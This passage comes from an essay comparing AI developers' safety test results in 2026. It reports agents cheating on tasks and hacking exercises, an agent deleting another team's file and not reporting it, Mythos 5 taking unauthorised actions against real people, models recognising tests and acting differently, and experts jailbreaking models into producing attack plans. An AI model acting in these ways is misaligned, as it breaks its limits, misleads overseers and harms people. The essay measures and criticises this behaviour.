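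Mythos 5 came out in June, Opus 5.5 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, so nearly all the improvement came between June and September. In those months Anthropic was investigating its models' intrusions and repairing its training and test environments. The timing suggests the near misses helped, but Anthropic changed so much at once that outsiders can't tell which change mattered.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results launched on 1 December 2026, includes an independent test of reward hacking, a related fault in which an agent cheats to complete a task instead of doing the work properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another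 team was still using and did not report it. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The British results on cheating are less encouraging. AISI gave models hacking exercises with explicit limits and counted attempts to go outside them. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, among three successive OpenAI models tested over 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Differences that small could easily be chance, so the rate of cheating did not clearly change as OpenAI's models became more capable.

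AISI has also measured how long its experts need to defeat safeguards against biological misuse. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long. AISI did not name the models, so the comparison may reflect a difference between two developers as well as progress over time. The experts still succeeded both times, and needing seven hours would do little to stop a determined attacker with their skills, though it would stop many people who lack them.

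| What the testers measured | Earlier model | Later model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox | 39% (Claude Mythos 5) | 3.1% (Claude Mythos 5.2) | Help Net Security |
| Cheating on ordinary tasks | 14.1% (Claude Opus 5) | 4.1% (Claude Opus 5.5) | Faisal |
| Cheating in hacking exercises | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) | 12.6% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | The Next Web |
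| Carrying out malicious tasks | 14% (Grok 4) | 30% (Grok 4.20) | xAI |
| Expert time to defeat biological safeguards | About 10 minutes (unnamed) | More than 7 hours (unnamed) | AISI |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, a recent case of a newer model falling short on safety, was planned for release in October 2026 but shelved in September. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

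The tests worked in this case, because OpenAI found a problem and didn't release the model to customers. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models on Gray Swan's test, at 0.8%. But that test covers only part of what was wrong with the shelved model, so the score doesn't establish that OpenAI has fixed the rest.

The episode also shows a bias in such comparisons, because public trackers cover only the models that developers release. If companies hold back their worst models, released models can get steadily safer while the models in training do not. That is good for customers, but training a model counts as an attempt even if the model is never released.

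### Developers compared at the same date

In Gray Swan's results, cheating rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. The four models with downloadable weights cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%. Given the margins of error, the exact order among the models that cheated least means little, but the gap between them and Grok is much too large to be chance.

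Google's results range almost as widely as the whole industry's. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash. The difference may be due partly to size, since Google's Flash models are smaller and cheaper than its best ones, and partly to improvements between generations. Whatever the cause, a company can have an adoption gap among its own products, because users of one model do not necessarily get the safety of another.

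Developers' rankings also depend on which risk is tested. Gray Swan measured how often at least one of 15 prompt-injection attacks succeeded. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), apparently a Ukrainian translation of a TechCrunch report, gives rates of 2.3% and 2.5% for two Gemini 4 models, with the Claude models close behind. The rate was 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for a downloadable model from Nvidia. Google could therefore share what it knows about resisting prompt injection with its competitors and learn from them how to reduce cheating.

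FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI models by attacking them, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or computer attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), it reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while an attacker could get past those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other developers already use. If its analysis is right, the weaker companies could close much of this gap by adopting those defences.

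Even the leaders' protection has gaps. In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that investigators got past the safeguards of all four in under 12 hours each and obtained plans for a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid. This is compatible with FAR.AI's result, because the office tested different dangers some months earlier and the strongest filters cover a narrow range of weapons.

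### Late adopters compared with the leaders of a year before

A late adopter could be well behind today's leaders and still be improving as fast as they did. To find out, researchers would have to run one unchanged test on the leaders' models in one year and on the late adopters' models in the next. They rarely do, partly because tests soon become too easy, so the available comparisons are rough.

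Moonshot seems to be a little over a year behind on prompt injection. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) collected the results developers had reported for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Success rates had fallen slightly over time, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. Attackers with 15 tries succeeded against Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% of the time, which would correspond to about 50% over ten if every try had the same independent chance of success. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter thinks attackers have become much more skilful, so Moonshot may be doing somewhat better than this comparison suggests.

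DeepSeek is further behind on refusing malicious requests. In the US government's tests of September 2025, the American models complied with 8% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak. Eight months later, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that attackers with little skill could get past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98–100% of the time in every field tested. The two tests used different questions and attacks, but differences in method are unlikely to explain so large a gap. A public jailbreak written for DeepSeek's previous model also worked unchanged on V4-Pro, so DeepSeek released the new model without fixing a weakness that was already publicly known.

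xAI's record on cheating is similar. Claude Opus 5 was already available by the beginning of September 2026, before Grok 4.7, yet Grok 4.7 cheated more than three times as often on Gray Swan's test. xAI had not reached the level of an older model from a competitor, although it had been publishing results on other people's safety tests for more than a year.

Kolter hopes the tracker will make developers compete to do better. It may, since a business choosing a model can now look up how often each one cheats. But the tracker is only days old, and there is little earlier evidence that late adopters acted on bad results.

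### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. METR had already raised this problem in its review of Claude Opus 4.6. In an alignment evaluation by Britain's AISI, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under test in 96% of cases, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

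Suppose a tester runs 500 scenarios, and in 20 of them (4%) the model doesn't suspect it is being tested. Even if it behaves perfectly in all 20, its true rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test could be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The other 480 runs would add little evidence about that rate if suspicion changes how the model acts.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a study by Apollo and OpenAI, reports that training OpenAI's o3 to avoid secretly breaking rules reduced its rate of covert rule-breaking from 13% to 0.4% in the study's tests. When the researchers altered the model's written reasoning about whether the situation was a test, it broke rules more often if it took the situation to be real and less often if it took it to be a test. Some of the apparent improvement therefore came from recognising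 tests.

Anthropic looks for this awareness inside the model as well as in what it writes. One AI system examines the model's internal calculations, and another judges whether recognition of a test shaped a real choice. Anthropic found this in 43% of its audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. The objection is fair because readers need the size of the effect to correct the other scores for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does list among its limitations that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

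Apollo ran into this problem in early 2026, when it examined Claude Opus 4.6. The model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without much more work. Apollo gave no formal assessment, which left other developers no conclusion to learn from.

One reply is that a model can suspect a test and still behave the same way. A careful model might consider the possibility every time and then act as though the consequences were real, which is what Anthropic asks of Claude. Suspicion can also make a model behave worse, if it decides that nobody will get hurt in a simulation, and its test scores would then exaggerate the danger.

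Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. When AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, so a mistaken belief that the scenario was simulated cannot fully explain them. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay, which looks like progress, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

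Developers can respond by relying less on staged tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and has AI agents search for misbehaviour. Real work is the best evidence because it contains no test to recognise, though a model might still suspect one. But monitoring finds faults only after they occur, and AISI reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Asking the model afterwards doesn't work well either. In AISI's own experiments, models that had tried to cheat described it as wrong less than half the time.

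### Training on known failures

A developer that learns its model cheats on a certain kind of task will train it to stop. The next model then scores better on that kind of task, whether it has become more honest in general or has only learned to avoid one trick. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't memorise the answers from training data, but developers can still train models on similar tasks. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, though it also sells private evaluations to developers.

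Training on known failures shouldn't count entirely against developers, because it is how a company uses what it has learned. Fixing one fault in every model is useful even if others remain. It is unclear how far such a fix extends, and the best check is a new test written by people who had no part in the fix. Gray Swan's cheating test and Anthropic's sandbox test both suggest that Claude models improved in the second half of 2026, so the models pass that check to some extent.

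Cheating can also become harder to find. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that several sources have seen models use more steps and more complex methods to exploit a test. A tester who looks only for older methods would wrongly record an improvement.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows that the cheating rate testers report can depend heavily on how carefully they look. Earlier reviews of a public hacking test had found cheating in 0.3% of all records or 3.4% of successful ones. Kouremetis, who works for the security company Dreadnode, had 1,518 records from 22 models checked individually. Without an instruction not to cheat, 37.1% of the successes involved cheating. The average success rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% if cheating did not count. Stricter instructions cut the share of runs with cheating from 33.0%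 to 8.5%, but made four models cheat more. Cheating rates from two testers are therefore hard to compare unless both looked equally carefully. Anthropic similarly warns that a model may get a low failure rate in the company's own audits because the testers did not find the situation that would make it fail.

### Rarer failures that do more harm

The total harm depends on how often a model fails, how many tasks it does and how much harm each failure causes. The failure rate in Anthropic's sandbox test fell from 39% to 3.1%, a factor of about 13. If that reduction carried over fully to real work, a company that ran 13 times as many agents would see about as many failures as before. If each failure also did twice the damage, the total harm would double.

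Defenders of the tests can reply that harm per failure need not rise as fast as ability, because developers can add monitors and limit what a model may do. They can add that a model with the old failure rate and the new abilities would be worse still. Both replies are right, but they make safety depend on controls around the model, which a test of the model alone does not measure. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2's misalignment is still low but describes the overall judgement as gathering data and then going by "vibes".

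Tests of a single agent can also miss what happens when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On new problems, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. A model can score well alone and still cheat most of the time in a team, and developers increasingly use models in teams.
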